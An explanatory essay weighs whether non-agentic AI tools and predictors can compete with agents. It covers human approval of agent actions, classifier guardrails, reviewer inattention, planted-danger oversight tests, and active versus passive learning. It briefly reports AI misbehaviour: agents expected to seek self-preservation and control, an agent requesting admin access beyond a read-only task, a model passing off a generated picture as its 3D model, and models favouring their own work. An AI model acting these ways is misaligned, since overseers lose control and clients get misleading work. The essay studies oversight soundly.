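# Can Non-Agentic AI Hold Its Own? The Disagreements Behind Optimism and Pessimism

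## What non-agentic AI is and where the two sides part

Non-agentic AI is AI built to output predictions, explanations or advice rather than to pursue outcomes in the world. An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions over many steps to achieve a goal. For example, a weather model is non-agentic, while a program that reads someone's email, books a flight and rebooks it after a cancellation is an agent.

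The leading AI companies are building agents, and some researchers think this is a mistake. They fear that a very capable system with goals of its own could escape human control, and they want to get most of the benefits of powerful AI from systems without goals. Others reply that such systems will do less, or will not stay goalless, or will lose out to agents that others build. The argument is more than a decade old, and much of its vocabulary comes from one essay.

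### Tools, oracles and predictors

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that worked on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental tasks. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, another user's repost of the relevant part, objects that the institute assumed AGI would be an agent, even though most software is what Karnofsky called a tool.

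Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. It considers several routes, scores each one on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the advice. Karnofsky then wrote the difference between a tool and an agent as two short sets of instructions. Both start by calculating which action A would maximize some parameter P, given an existing data set D. The tool then summarizes that calculation for a person, including what A would probably lead to and which other actions scored well, while the agent executes A.

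All of the planning can therefore be the same in both versions. Karnofsky argued that wherever programmers can separate the first step from the second, they can choose which second step to write. He saw no reason to expect the tool version to deceive anyone, because nothing in it instructs the program to make P large in the world. If more data would help, the tool can display a proposal for collecting some, and people can decide whether to do so.

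Karnofsky insisted that a tool is different from an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, though the two sound alike. The oracles he had read about had goals, and the proposals were either to lock such a system in a box or to give it a goal that would make it answer helpfully. A tool in his sense has no goal, so neither precaution applies.

A predictor is an even narrower kind of model, trained only to give accurate probabilities for statements. The best-known project of this kind belongs to LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025, as Booth (2025) reported in *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example in which the input is the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05. Unlike Karnofsky's tool, which searches through possible actions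 and ranks them by how well they serve a purpose, a predictor doesn't rank actions. Anyone who wants advice from it must ask about each option and compare the answers, so the purpose comes from the person or system making the comparison.

### Agency by degrees

The display-or-execute test has a yes-or-no answer. *The Scientist AI*, a LawZero overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, instead splits agency into three components that a system can have more or less of. Affordances are the actions open to the system. A scale can only show a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer some outcomes and to favor behavior that leads to them. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning.

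The basic route planner is good at finding routes, but its only affordance is a screen. If it starts rerouting drivers mid-journey without asking, it makes a choice that the driver used to make, though the driver can still refuse to turn. Connecting it to the steering and brakes greatly increases its affordances, even if its route-finding doesn't improve. The self-driving car is also more goal-directed, because it keeps correcting its course until it arrives, while the basic planner stops once it has shown a route. A car that drives itself on highways but returns control to the driver in town is somewhere in between, and there is no obvious point at which a tool becomes an agent.

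Even the plain map's affordances are not quite zero, because it affects the world through its users. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer and one of the main doubters, points out in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that countless drivers follow its directions and so change the traffic, sometimes for the worse. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, likewise accept that an AI confined to an isolated computer can still affect the world through the people who operate it.

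Goal-directedness is harder to define than affordances. Fornasiere and colleagues say a system has a goal when it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. By this definition, a chess engine has a goal because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier that only learns to match its observations has no goal, but it would have one if its designers arbitrarily gave one category double weight. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio's 2025 paper, uses similar examples, and a reader objected to them in a comment on the forum LessWrong. The reader wrote that one could train a classifier to grade chess moves by quality, and that it would become an agent only because somebody labels its outputs "moves".

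This is a good objection to any claim about a model alone. It is weaker against claims about whole systems, because a program that grades chess moves doesn't play chess until another program picks the highest-graded move and makes it. LawZero's researchers concede something similar. They write that a model that has only learned the patterns of human text is not goal-directed as a predictor, but that further training can easily make it so, and so can a scaffold. A scaffold is the software around a model that feeds it information, carries out its outputs and calls it again. It therefore makes sense to classify the whole system as people run it.

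LawZero is betting that developers can make AI more intelligent while limiting its affordances and goal-directedness. Without affordances, even a highly intelligent system with goals cannot act on them. If it has many affordances but no goals, it has no reason to use them toward one end rather than another.

### Scientist AI

Scientist AI is the design that follows from this bet, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) is the newest account of it. Software first rewrites ordinary training text as a record of who said what, so that a web page claiming the Earth is flat becomes evidence about the people who claim it. Only things like direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven mathematics enter as facts. Developers then train the Predictor on this data to estimate how likely any statement is to be true, and nothing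 in the training rewards it for what happens after it answers. A second component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements, much like the steps of a proof sketch, and the Predictor judges them to improve its estimate. Finally, a guardrail compares the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of staying silent, and blocks answers or actions whose estimated harm is too high. In LawZero's toy case, a user asks whether certain steps would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%, but the guardrail estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to harm, so the user gets no prediction. Bengio and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor, and they put any agency that users need into scaffold code that people can audit. Parts of the design are still unbuilt. For example, the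 paper lists requirements for the step that rewrites the data but gives no finished algorithm.

### What "viable" has to mean

People who ask whether non-agentic AI is viable tend to conflate three questions. The first is whether it is useful enough for people to choose it. The second is whether it is stable, meaning that it stays non-agentic as it becomes more capable and people build on it. The third is whether it can compete well enough to remain in use when others build agents.

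A system can meet one criterion and fail another. A popular route planner is useful, but it is not stable if its makers let it do a little more of the driving every year. A predictor could stay free of goals forever and still be too slow or awkward for most work. A useful, stable system could disappear within a few years if the firms that relied on it lost their customers to firms that ran agents.

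How much of this matters depends on what the AI is used for. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed using Scientist AI as a tool for human scientists, as a guardrail on other people's agents, and as a help in building smarter AI safely. A guardrail only has to beat agents at judging what they propose to do, and it would have more to check as agents spread. But non-agentic AI would have to pass all three tests to replace agents, and most of the disagreement is about whether it can replace them.

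### Who hopes and who doubts

Karnofsky was hopeful in 2012 because practically all software could run as a tool. He expected the same of AGI by default, and thought that such a powerful tool might help solve the safety problem for agents. He has since become less sure, so listing him simply as an optimist would be out of date. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, the long document behind his September 2016 blog post *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, he wrote that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for results, might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. He still saw potential in tools, but also a greater risk that the approach would prove infeasible. He later joined the AI company Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.

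Bengio's hope for non-agentic AI comes from his distrust of agents. Self-preservation and control over one's surroundings help with almost any goal, so he expects capable agents to acquire these aims whatever their developers intended. He returned to this concern in September 2026, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, after months of incidents in which agents had seriously misbehaved. But he thinks understanding does not require agency, so a system can propose a hypothesis or design a good experiment without wanting anything. He also hopes countries will find it easier to agree on limits if they can get many of the benefits of AI more safely.

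In *Keep The Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that tool AI can give people almost everything they want, so humanity can refuse to build uncontrollable AGI and superintelligence and still build many other kinds of AI. He thinks the danger lies in combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Aguirre, also argues for tools over AGI. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, has described advanced AI as a large collection of services, each with a bounded task, and no single agent in charge.

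Branwen is among the doubters. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, he argues that agents will win in the market because they act without waiting for a human. He also expects them to be more intelligent than tools, because the skills of choosing actions help a system learn and reason.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares worry that AI agents may emerge whether or not anyone chooses to build them. In *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers grow AIs rather than craft them, so engineers cannot get a docile tool just by wishing for one. Training that makes a system more effective, they say, also tends to make it more driven. They add that companies are trying to build agents anyway, because users want them and investors are excited about them. Yudkowsky's older complaint about Karnofsky's proposal is that "just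 make suggestions" does not specify a design. A program that picks the best way to explain a plan to a person is already optimizing something about that person, and somebody has to specify what.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers on how AI might develop beyond human level, makes a point relevant to this dispute. If some mental tasks still require humans while AI does the rest cheaply, the human tasks become bottlenecks, and the pressure to automate them rises. That incentive could exist even if no task strictly needed an agent.

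### Six cruxes

A crux is a question whose answer, if a person knew it, would change their conclusion on the larger dispute. One crux for Karnofsky was whether agents would be easier to build than tools. In 2012 he thought this was possible but unlikely. When he came to think it more likely, his confidence in the whole approach dropped. Many disagreements are not cruxes. For example, two people could argue about whether Google Maps has a goal without changing their views on what companies should build.

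Six questions look like cruxes here:

1. How much speed, money and accuracy do people give up when a human has to approve each action before an AI takes it?
2. Does acting in the world make a system better at learning and reasoning, or can a system that only predicts keep up?
3. Do tools turn into agents, either because someone adds software that acts on their outputs or because goals form inside them during training?
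4. Which valuable tasks need an agent, and which need only good predictions or advice?
5. Can companies or governments write a shared limit on autonomy, check that others keep to it, and enforce it?
6. What do rivals do when one company or country holds back?

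## What it costs to have a human approve each action

Human approval is a compromise between Karnofsky's tool, which only displays a plan, and his agent, which executes it. The AI proposes an action, and the software carries it out only after a person approves it. How long this compromise can last depends on the autonomy premium, the extra value people gain by letting an AI act freely instead of limiting it to advice or approved actions. Branwen expects the premium to grow as AI improves, until few firms are willing to give it up.

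### Why reviewers become the bottleneck

Branwen's economic argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about jobs in which only some steps get faster. If review takes a share h of the total time, removing it speeds up the job by a factor of 1/(1 − h), so the job runs about 11% faster if review took 10% of the time and twice as fast if it took half. Branwen's example is high-frequency trading, where programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, the firm trades at half the speed of a rival with no overseer, which is a crippling disadvantage in that business.

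Human review becomes a bigger handicap as the AI gets faster. Suppose an AI needs 50 minutes to prepare a change to a company's website, and an employee needs another 50 minutes to review it. Dropping the review cuts the job from 100 minutes to 50, making it twice as fast. If a better model does its part in 5 minutes, the job takes 55 minutes with review and 5 without, so dropping the review makes it eleven times faster. A company that keeps the review gets the job done only 1.8 times faster with the new model, even though the model itself is ten times faster.

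Elevenfold is an upper limit, because it assumes that review is the only thing people do. If someone also spends 20 minutes explaining what the change should be, the job takes 75 minutes with review and 25 without, so the gain is threefold. The gain is smaller still if unreviewed work needs repairs later. A person waiting for an agent can also do other work, and a firm can run several agents so that one is always working. This reduces some of the delay but doesn't add reviewers. At 50 minutes per review, one person can approve nine jobs in an eight-hour day, no matter how many agents are waiting.

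A large speedup in one step of a job can produce a much smaller speedup in the whole job. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In a July 2026 note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, Thomas Kwa estimated that this makes individual researchers there more than twice as productive. He did not infer an eightfold gain, since research involves more than merging code.

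Human review can also make the result worse. Branwen gives the example of "advanced chess", in which people play with help from chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters did well by choosing among moves the program suggested. By about 2007, the programs were so strong that human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games. People now contribute mostly by preparing openings.

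### When a check pays for itself

People review an AI's actions because some may be harmful. Amdahl's law treats review as pure delay, so a fair calculation also has to include the harm that review prevents. Let p be the chance that an action is bad, d the share of bad actions that the reviewer catches, L the loss if a bad action goes through, and c the cost of the review, including the delay. Reviewing an action is worthwhile when p·d·L > c.

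Suppose each bad action costs $5,000, a reviewer catches 60% of bad actions, and each review costs $40. If 2% of actions are bad, a review prevents $60 of loss on average, which is more than it costs. If a better model gets only 0.5% of actions wrong, the same review prevents $15 of loss and still costs $40. Review breaks even at an error rate of about 1.3%, so a fairly ordinary improvement in the model can make reviewing every action cost more than it saves.

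| Situation | p | d | L | Loss prevented per check | Worth $40? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2% | 60% | $5,000 | $60 | Yes |
| More reliable AI | 0.5% | 60% | $5,000 | $15 | No |
| Careless reviewer | 2% | 10% | $5,000 | $10 | No |
| Rare but very costly error | 0.01% | 60% | $5 million | $300 | Yes |

Faster AI raises c, because when an agent can do a day's work in an hour, an hour of waiting for approval holds up a day's work. More reliable AI lowers p, but it also lowers d, because someone who has approved several hundred good proposals in a row stops expecting a bad one and checks less carefully. Branwen expects people to check a tool less as they come to trust it, and eventually to lose the skill to check it properly, much as drivers who always follow GPS directions stop learning the roads.

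The factors so far favor dropping the check, but the loss L can favor keeping it, since people tend to give a reliable system bigger jobs. Branwen cites the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012 when faulty software began placing orders. He uses the case to explain why people couldn't step in fast enough, since no profitable firm in that business can keep many humans in the loop. The case is also a good argument for reviewing software before it goes live. Nobody could have approved every trade, but a careful check beforehand would have cost almost nothing compared with the loss.

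Companies may also keep checking high-loss actions because it takes a lot of evidence to justify stopping. In the $5,000 example, a company needs about 225 actions in a row without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below the break-even rate of 1.3%. If a bad action costs $5 million, the break-even rate is about one in 75,000, and the company needs about 225,000 actions in a row without an error. For many kinds of decision, nobody will collect that many cases while a human reviews every one.

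The formula's result also depends on whose losses L includes. A company that counts only its own losses will set L too low when the harm falls on strangers, and it will drop the check too soon.

### Three comparisons that studies confuse

To put real numbers into these formulas, one would want to know how much time approval takes, how often agents do something bad, and how much of it people catch. There is a lot of research on AI and productivity, but it makes at least three different comparisons:

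- AI help against no AI help, with a person in charge either way
- supervised against unsupervised agents
- non-agentic against agentic systems

The loss from requiring human approval is the gap between supervised and unsupervised agents. The full autonomy premium also includes the gap between non-agentic and agentic systems. The most careful experiments, which people often cite in arguments about autonomy, measure neither gap because they compare having AI help with having none.

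In the best-known trial, run in 2025, METR paid experienced open-source developers to work on their own projects and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had sped them up. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 2% to 39% longer. A reanalysis, *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, found that the data were compatible with both large speed-ups and large slowdowns in repeated trials. The result is also out of date, since the tools are from early 2025.

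*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The trial ran into trouble because developers increasingly refused to take part, as they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made these problems worse.

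METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the 10 developers who returned from the first trial and by 4% for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero. The researchers think the true gain is larger, because the people and tasks missing from the trial are likely the ones that AI helps most. Some developers also had trouble reporting their hours because they worked on something unrelated while an agent ran. This makes the trial's time measurements less reliable, but it also suggests that developers lose less time waiting for an agent than a simple application of Amdahl's law implies.

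METR has since tried a design that avoids the refusals by giving everyone AI. Its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, both Anthropic models. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program, a script for fine-tuning an AI model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot compares a stronger AI with a weaker one, each working alongside a human. If anything, the result is mildly encouraging for human approval, because the better model made supervised work much faster too.

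Surveys give larger estimates that are harder to trust. In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, who typically reported that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. The researchers doubted the size of the effect, and developers studied in 2025 had felt faster when they were slower. The survey also covered AI tools in general, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from letting the tools act without asking for approval.

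### What agents deliver on their own

Other tests have AI agents work without a human helper. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, October 2025) introduced a benchmark that gives agents real freelance projects, such as floor plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. Human experts decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as a professional's. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the 240 projects took their original freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200.

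The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects at launch. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. The latest score, 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, comes from Anthropic's own comparisons and appears in Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026). Only part of the rise comes from better models. The 2025 agents had a budget of $30 per project, while Fable 5 had $150, better software around it, and a second AI that criticized its work and sent it back for revision.

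The index compares unsupervised agents with human professionals. It has no group in which a freelancer supervises the agent, so it cannot show how much supervision would add or cost. It does give an estimate of p for whole projects, since 41.3% are acceptable and 58.7% are not. Suppose a client who accepts a bad result loses the median price of $200. A reviewer who catches 60% of the failures then prevents about $70 of loss per project, compared with about $117 for the agents of 2025. A $40 review at the end would still save money, but much less than a year earlier.

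It is unclear whether someone can review such work properly for $40. For one project, a bathroom redesign, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 submitted a good-looking picture that it had made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and untextured. A reviewer would have to open the 3D file to notice. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that helped develop the index, tried an automated judge, which put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9% when human experts put it at 6.25%. Reviewing specialized work well takes specialized skills, and a quick look by a person or an AI may catch far fewer than 60% of the failures.

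These projects are also more self-contained than most jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that a high score on such self-contained tasks doesn't mean AI can do a whole profession. Their employer, the research group Epoch AI, has built a test from its own work, with tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. When the work was graded by hand, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more. A month earlier, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) had put the leading models at 65%, so the top score rose quickly.

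This again compares unsupervised AI with a human standard, but it bears on approval because the models preferred their own output to better human work. A company that replaced human approval by asking the same model to judge its own work would probably catch few mistakes. Checks by a separate system may do better, as the critic in the freelance projects did.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. If every change took equal time, doing the other 12% instantly would speed up the whole by only about 14%. But the 88% figure describes how one company works and provides none of the three comparisons. "Steer or contribute" also covers much more than approval, and the figure doesn't measure what would happen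 to those changes if people were less involved.

### How carefully people approve

The best evidence on supervision comes from Anthropic, whose programming agent Claude Code used to ask for permission before each action by default. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably for harmless commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced an ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

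Testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while an automated classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% once they had seen 50 or more requests.

With d at 13.6%, the $40 review from the earlier example prevents $13.60 of loss instead of $60. A careless click takes a few seconds and costs much less than $40, so it could still be worthwhile if the agent didn't have to wait for it. But human approval adds very little to the classifier. Of the 1,053 dangerous commands, people caught six that the classifier let through. If 2% of actions were bad and each bad action cost $5,000, adding a human to the classifier would prevent about 57 cents of loss per action.

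These results probably understate how well people can review requests, because the testers worked in an environment built for the study and had nothing of their own at stake. Someone who might delete their employer's customer database has more reason to read the request. Anthropic also sells the agent and benefits when customers let it run longer. The company has some evidence from real use, in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. But users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

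The speed data have the same weakness. Anthropic reports that users of the automatic mode in its business plans submit about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes ready for review). If the change in settings caused all of this increase, then by Amdahl's law approval had been taking 20% of users' time. That is a real loss, but far smaller than the elevenfold gap in the example. One reason may be that these users still review the finished code, so automatic mode removes only the constant interruptions.

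People also take some kinds of approval more seriously than others. Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission requests, but they reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work. Some of these rejections must reflect taste rather than danger, but people still seem to pay attention when the question is worth their time. A firm that asks its staff to approve one plan and one finished product, instead of the two hundred commands in between, would lower c and probably raise d. It would also lose the chance to stop a bad step partway through the task, which matters if the step is irreversible.

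Many users had already stopped approving each command by then. An earlier Anthropic study, from February 2026 and reported by The Decoder, found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving everything beforehand to watching and stepping in when something looked wrong. Anthropic's researchers note in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026, available from The Greek Courier) that manual approval was the default setting, so part of the change may just be people adjusting the product to suit them.

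In August Anthropic made the classifier the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. The agent goes back to asking for approval only if the classifier blocks it three times in a row or twenty times in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which is consistent with the break-even formula.

This supports Branwen's side on one point, because a major developer dropped human approval of each action as soon as it had a less burdensome substitute. But the substitute is a kind of guardrail, and non-agentic AI could do that job. In one of Anthropic's examples, an employee asked Claude for read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. The classifier detected the mismatch. It only had to assess accurately whether the action fit the request, which didn't require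 goals of its own. LawZero's proposed guardrail for other people's agents also relies on one system to act and another to assess its actions.

Older research also helps explain why human approval can be weak. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The result depended largely on which was better alone. When classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 69%, which was worse than the AI alone.

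The experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly involve single decisions, so they provide little evidence about agents that work for hours. But comparing human-AI teams with AI alone is close to comparing supervised AI with unsupervised AI. Anthropic's tester study is newer and closer to the case in question, and its results are similar. A person who is worse than the AI at recognizing mistakes will not become a good safeguard just by having final approval. Someone who knows something the AI doesn't, such as what the client really wanted, can still help a lot.

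### Removing the check in stages

A pilot in Utah shows how an authority can loosen approval of an AI's actions in stages. In October 2026, the state began letting an AI from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. Physicians then review the decisions afterward until the 500th patient, and check a weekly sample from then on.

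Each stage lowers c, and the earlier stages are supposed to show whether p is low enough to allow it. But if the physicians found no errors in a hundred patients, they could be 95% confident only that the error rate was below about 3%. After 500 patients without an error, the limit would be about 0.6%. Utah can accept this uncertainty because L is small. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin, so a bad choice will usually do little damage. The same schedule would be reckless for chemotherapy, where a bad choice could do serious harm.

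The pilot also depends on physicians looking as carefully at the 90th patient as at the first. If their attention drops as it did among Anthropic's testers, finding no mistakes after 100 patients could mean that the AI made none or that the physicians missed them. Inserting a few deliberately wrong prescriptions, and stopping them before they reach a patient, would help show whether physicians are still catching mistakes.

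### The missing experiment

There is even less evidence comparing non-agentic with agentic systems than there is on supervision. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) provides the closest evidence, using records of about two quadrillion tokens, the small chunks of text that AI models process. Slightly more than half came from agents. Tsyvinski measured each US public company's exposure to agents by how closely its share price moved with weekly agent use. Companies with one standard deviation more exposure had 2.1% lower growth in job postings over the next six months. Exposure to AI in general made no significant difference once Tsyvinski accounted for agents.

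This fits the idea that businesses get something from agents that they don't get from other AI. But share prices are an indirect measure of exposure, and fewer job postings don't necessarily mean that agents do the work better. No one gave both kinds of system the same task. The data also don't separate closely supervised agents from ones that run all night, so they can't show whether human approval would erase the difference.

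None of these studies varies only how often a person has to approve while keeping the model and tasks the same. Such an experiment wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers would give one model with one scaffold a fixed set of tasks, and randomly assign an approval rule to each attempt. A person would approve every action, only the plan and the finished work, only the finished work, or nothing. Another group of people could carry out every step themselves with advice from the same model, which would bring the experiment closer to measuring the whole autonomy premium.

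The researchers would need to record the total time, the time people spend on review, the quality of the result as judged by experts who don't know which rule applied, and the work of fixing mistakes later. They should keep speed separate from value, as METR (2026) does in its survey, because a person may do other useful work while waiting for an agent. Real disasters would be too rare to count, since an error rate of 0.5% would produce only about five bad actions in a thousand. The researchers could instead plant dangerous proposals in a sealed test environment, as Anthropic did, and measure how many get past each rule.

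A study comparing approval rules seems affordable. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a proposal on LessWrong, estimates that testing a model on 50 tasks, each taking a software engineer about an hour with AI help, would cost roughly $10,000, and perhaps ten times as much with experts in a valuable field. Testing five approval rules would multiply the cost by about five, or more if attempts take longer under close supervision. The proposal also stresses swapping engineers between tasks so that one very fast person doesn't distort the result.

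Repeating the experiment with successive models would test Branwen's prediction. If he is right, the speed gap between approving every action and approving none should widen each time the AI gets faster. The planted errors would show what a company loses by giving up approval, and whether approving only the plan and the finished work catches nearly as many errors as approving every action.

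## Whether learning by acting makes a system more capable

Agents might outcompete non-agentic AIs even if needing human approval were no disadvantage, because agents might be smarter. This is Branwen's second argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, and he gives it more weight than the economic one. He expects a system that chooses its own data, computations and experiments to become better at prediction as well as at action. If so, even a company that only wanted good predictions would have a reason to build an agent.

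A learner can need less data if it chooses what to collect based on earlier results. Suppose an engineer wants to know, to within one degree, the temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees at which a part fails. If the engineer has to pick all the tests in advance, about 1,000 are needed. If each test can depend on the last result, the engineer can start at 500, move to 250 or 750, and keep halving the range, finishing after ten tests. Branwen cites a general result of this kind from a 2010 survey by Settles. On a toy problem, choosing the examples cuts the number needed to reach an error of ε from around 1/ε to around log(1/ε).

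He finds similar gains from choice almost everywhere in machine learning. Neural networks do better when they can give more weight to some parts of an input (called attention), spend longer on hard questions, or train more on difficult examples. Choice also helps outside the network. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict human moves and then played against itself, which raised it from professional to superhuman level. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so a model trained only on their games has no examples of what follows from those mistakes. Random data can be even worse. A large collection of random robot-arm movements may not contain a single successful grip for a passive learner to learn from.

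### An agent can always do nothing

Branwen also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can turn itself into a tool by taking no actions except giving answers, so it performs as well as the tool even where acting doesn't help, and better where it does.

The logic is sound, since the maximum over a set is never smaller than the maximum over part of it. But it applies only to the best possible systems, and companies can build only what they can train on a limited budget. Branwen himself says the agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting and enough time to benefit from exploration. He also concedes that training can take much more computing power, and that reinforcement learning (RL) is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch. An agent that uses half its training budget to learn when to act could easily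 predict worse than a tool that uses the same budget entirely for prediction.

The proof also doesn't account for safety. An agent that can refrain from sending an email may still send it, while a system without email access can't. A hospital might accept slightly worse predictions to rule out that risk.

Its biggest weakness, though, is that "acting" covers both operations inside a computer and interventions in the outside world, such as running an experiment on patients. Paying more attention to one corner of a photo, choosing training examples from a stored collection, and searching for a better network design change nothing outside the computer. A predictor can do all of these and remain non-agentic in the sense that matters here, and Scientist AI can use the same attention-based networks as today's language models.

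Branwen replies that there is no hard boundary between an algorithm and its environment, only many layers, and that a system can do more when it controls more of them. He's right about the boundary, but a web search has far smaller effects than a clinical trial. Bengio and colleagues use that difference in an appendix to their 2026 paper, where they allow the scaffold to search databases or run code when this reduces the error on the current question. The results may inform the Predictor's answer, but they must not train it to steer the world through its searches. The paper leaves the design of a Scientist AI with full tool use to later work.

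Non-agentic systems can therefore also do much of what Branwen describes. His case is harder to answer for things that a learner can find out only by changing the world.

### What observation alone cannot show

Suppose a health database covers 10,000 people, half of whom exercise. Over ten years, exercisers have a 2% chance of a heart attack and the others have a 6% chance. A supplement has no effect, but 80% of the exercisers take it, compared with 20% of the others. Of the 5,000 people who take it, 140 have heart attacks (2.8%). Of the 5,000 who don't, 260 do (5.2%).

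If the database doesn't record exercise, it looks just as it would if the supplement cut the risk almost in half. Exercise is a confounder, a hidden factor that affects both who takes the supplement and who gets ill. Ten million more records of the same kind wouldn't show which explanation is right. A model could correctly predict that someone who takes the supplement has a 2.8% risk of a heart attack and still be wrong about what would happen if doctors gave it to everyone. In that case, 4% would have heart attacks, as before. A doctor who assigned the supplement by coin flip would find a risk of about 4% in both groups, showing that the supplement has no effect.

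The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* uses this as an objection to LawZero's plan. It argues that nobody can deduce the correct causal model without taking actions or making causal assumptions, so a lab that stops its AI from exploring will always be behind labs that don't.

But with suitable assumptions, a passive learner can infer a lot about causes. If the database does record exercise, and exercise is the only confounder, the learner can compare exercisers who take the supplement with exercisers who don't and find a 2% risk in both groups. A commenter on the post suggested also assuming that causes generally come before their effects and that people are usually right when they say one thing causes another. The post's author replied that a system relying on these assumptions would be an index of human knowledge, not a scientist.

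The index is more useful than this reply suggests, because a passive learner can read the reports of thousands of randomized trials and learn the results of other people's actions. Bengio and colleagues plan to include data from medical studies and replicated experiments in the training set. A model trained on such data could learn how often promising supplements turn out to be useless. For a supplement that nobody has tested, it should report that the risk could be anywhere from 2.8% to 4%.

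Someone still has to run the new trial, but it doesn't have to be the system that planned it. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues argued that predictions are enough to design experiments. In the supplement case, a scaffold could query the Predictor for the result each explanation implies in each possible study. Both explanations imply the same result for another survey, so a survey wouldn't help choose between them. For a coin-flip trial, one implies 2.8% against 5.2% and the other implies 4% in both groups, so the trial is worth running. People could then approve it, and its results would enter the data for a later training run.

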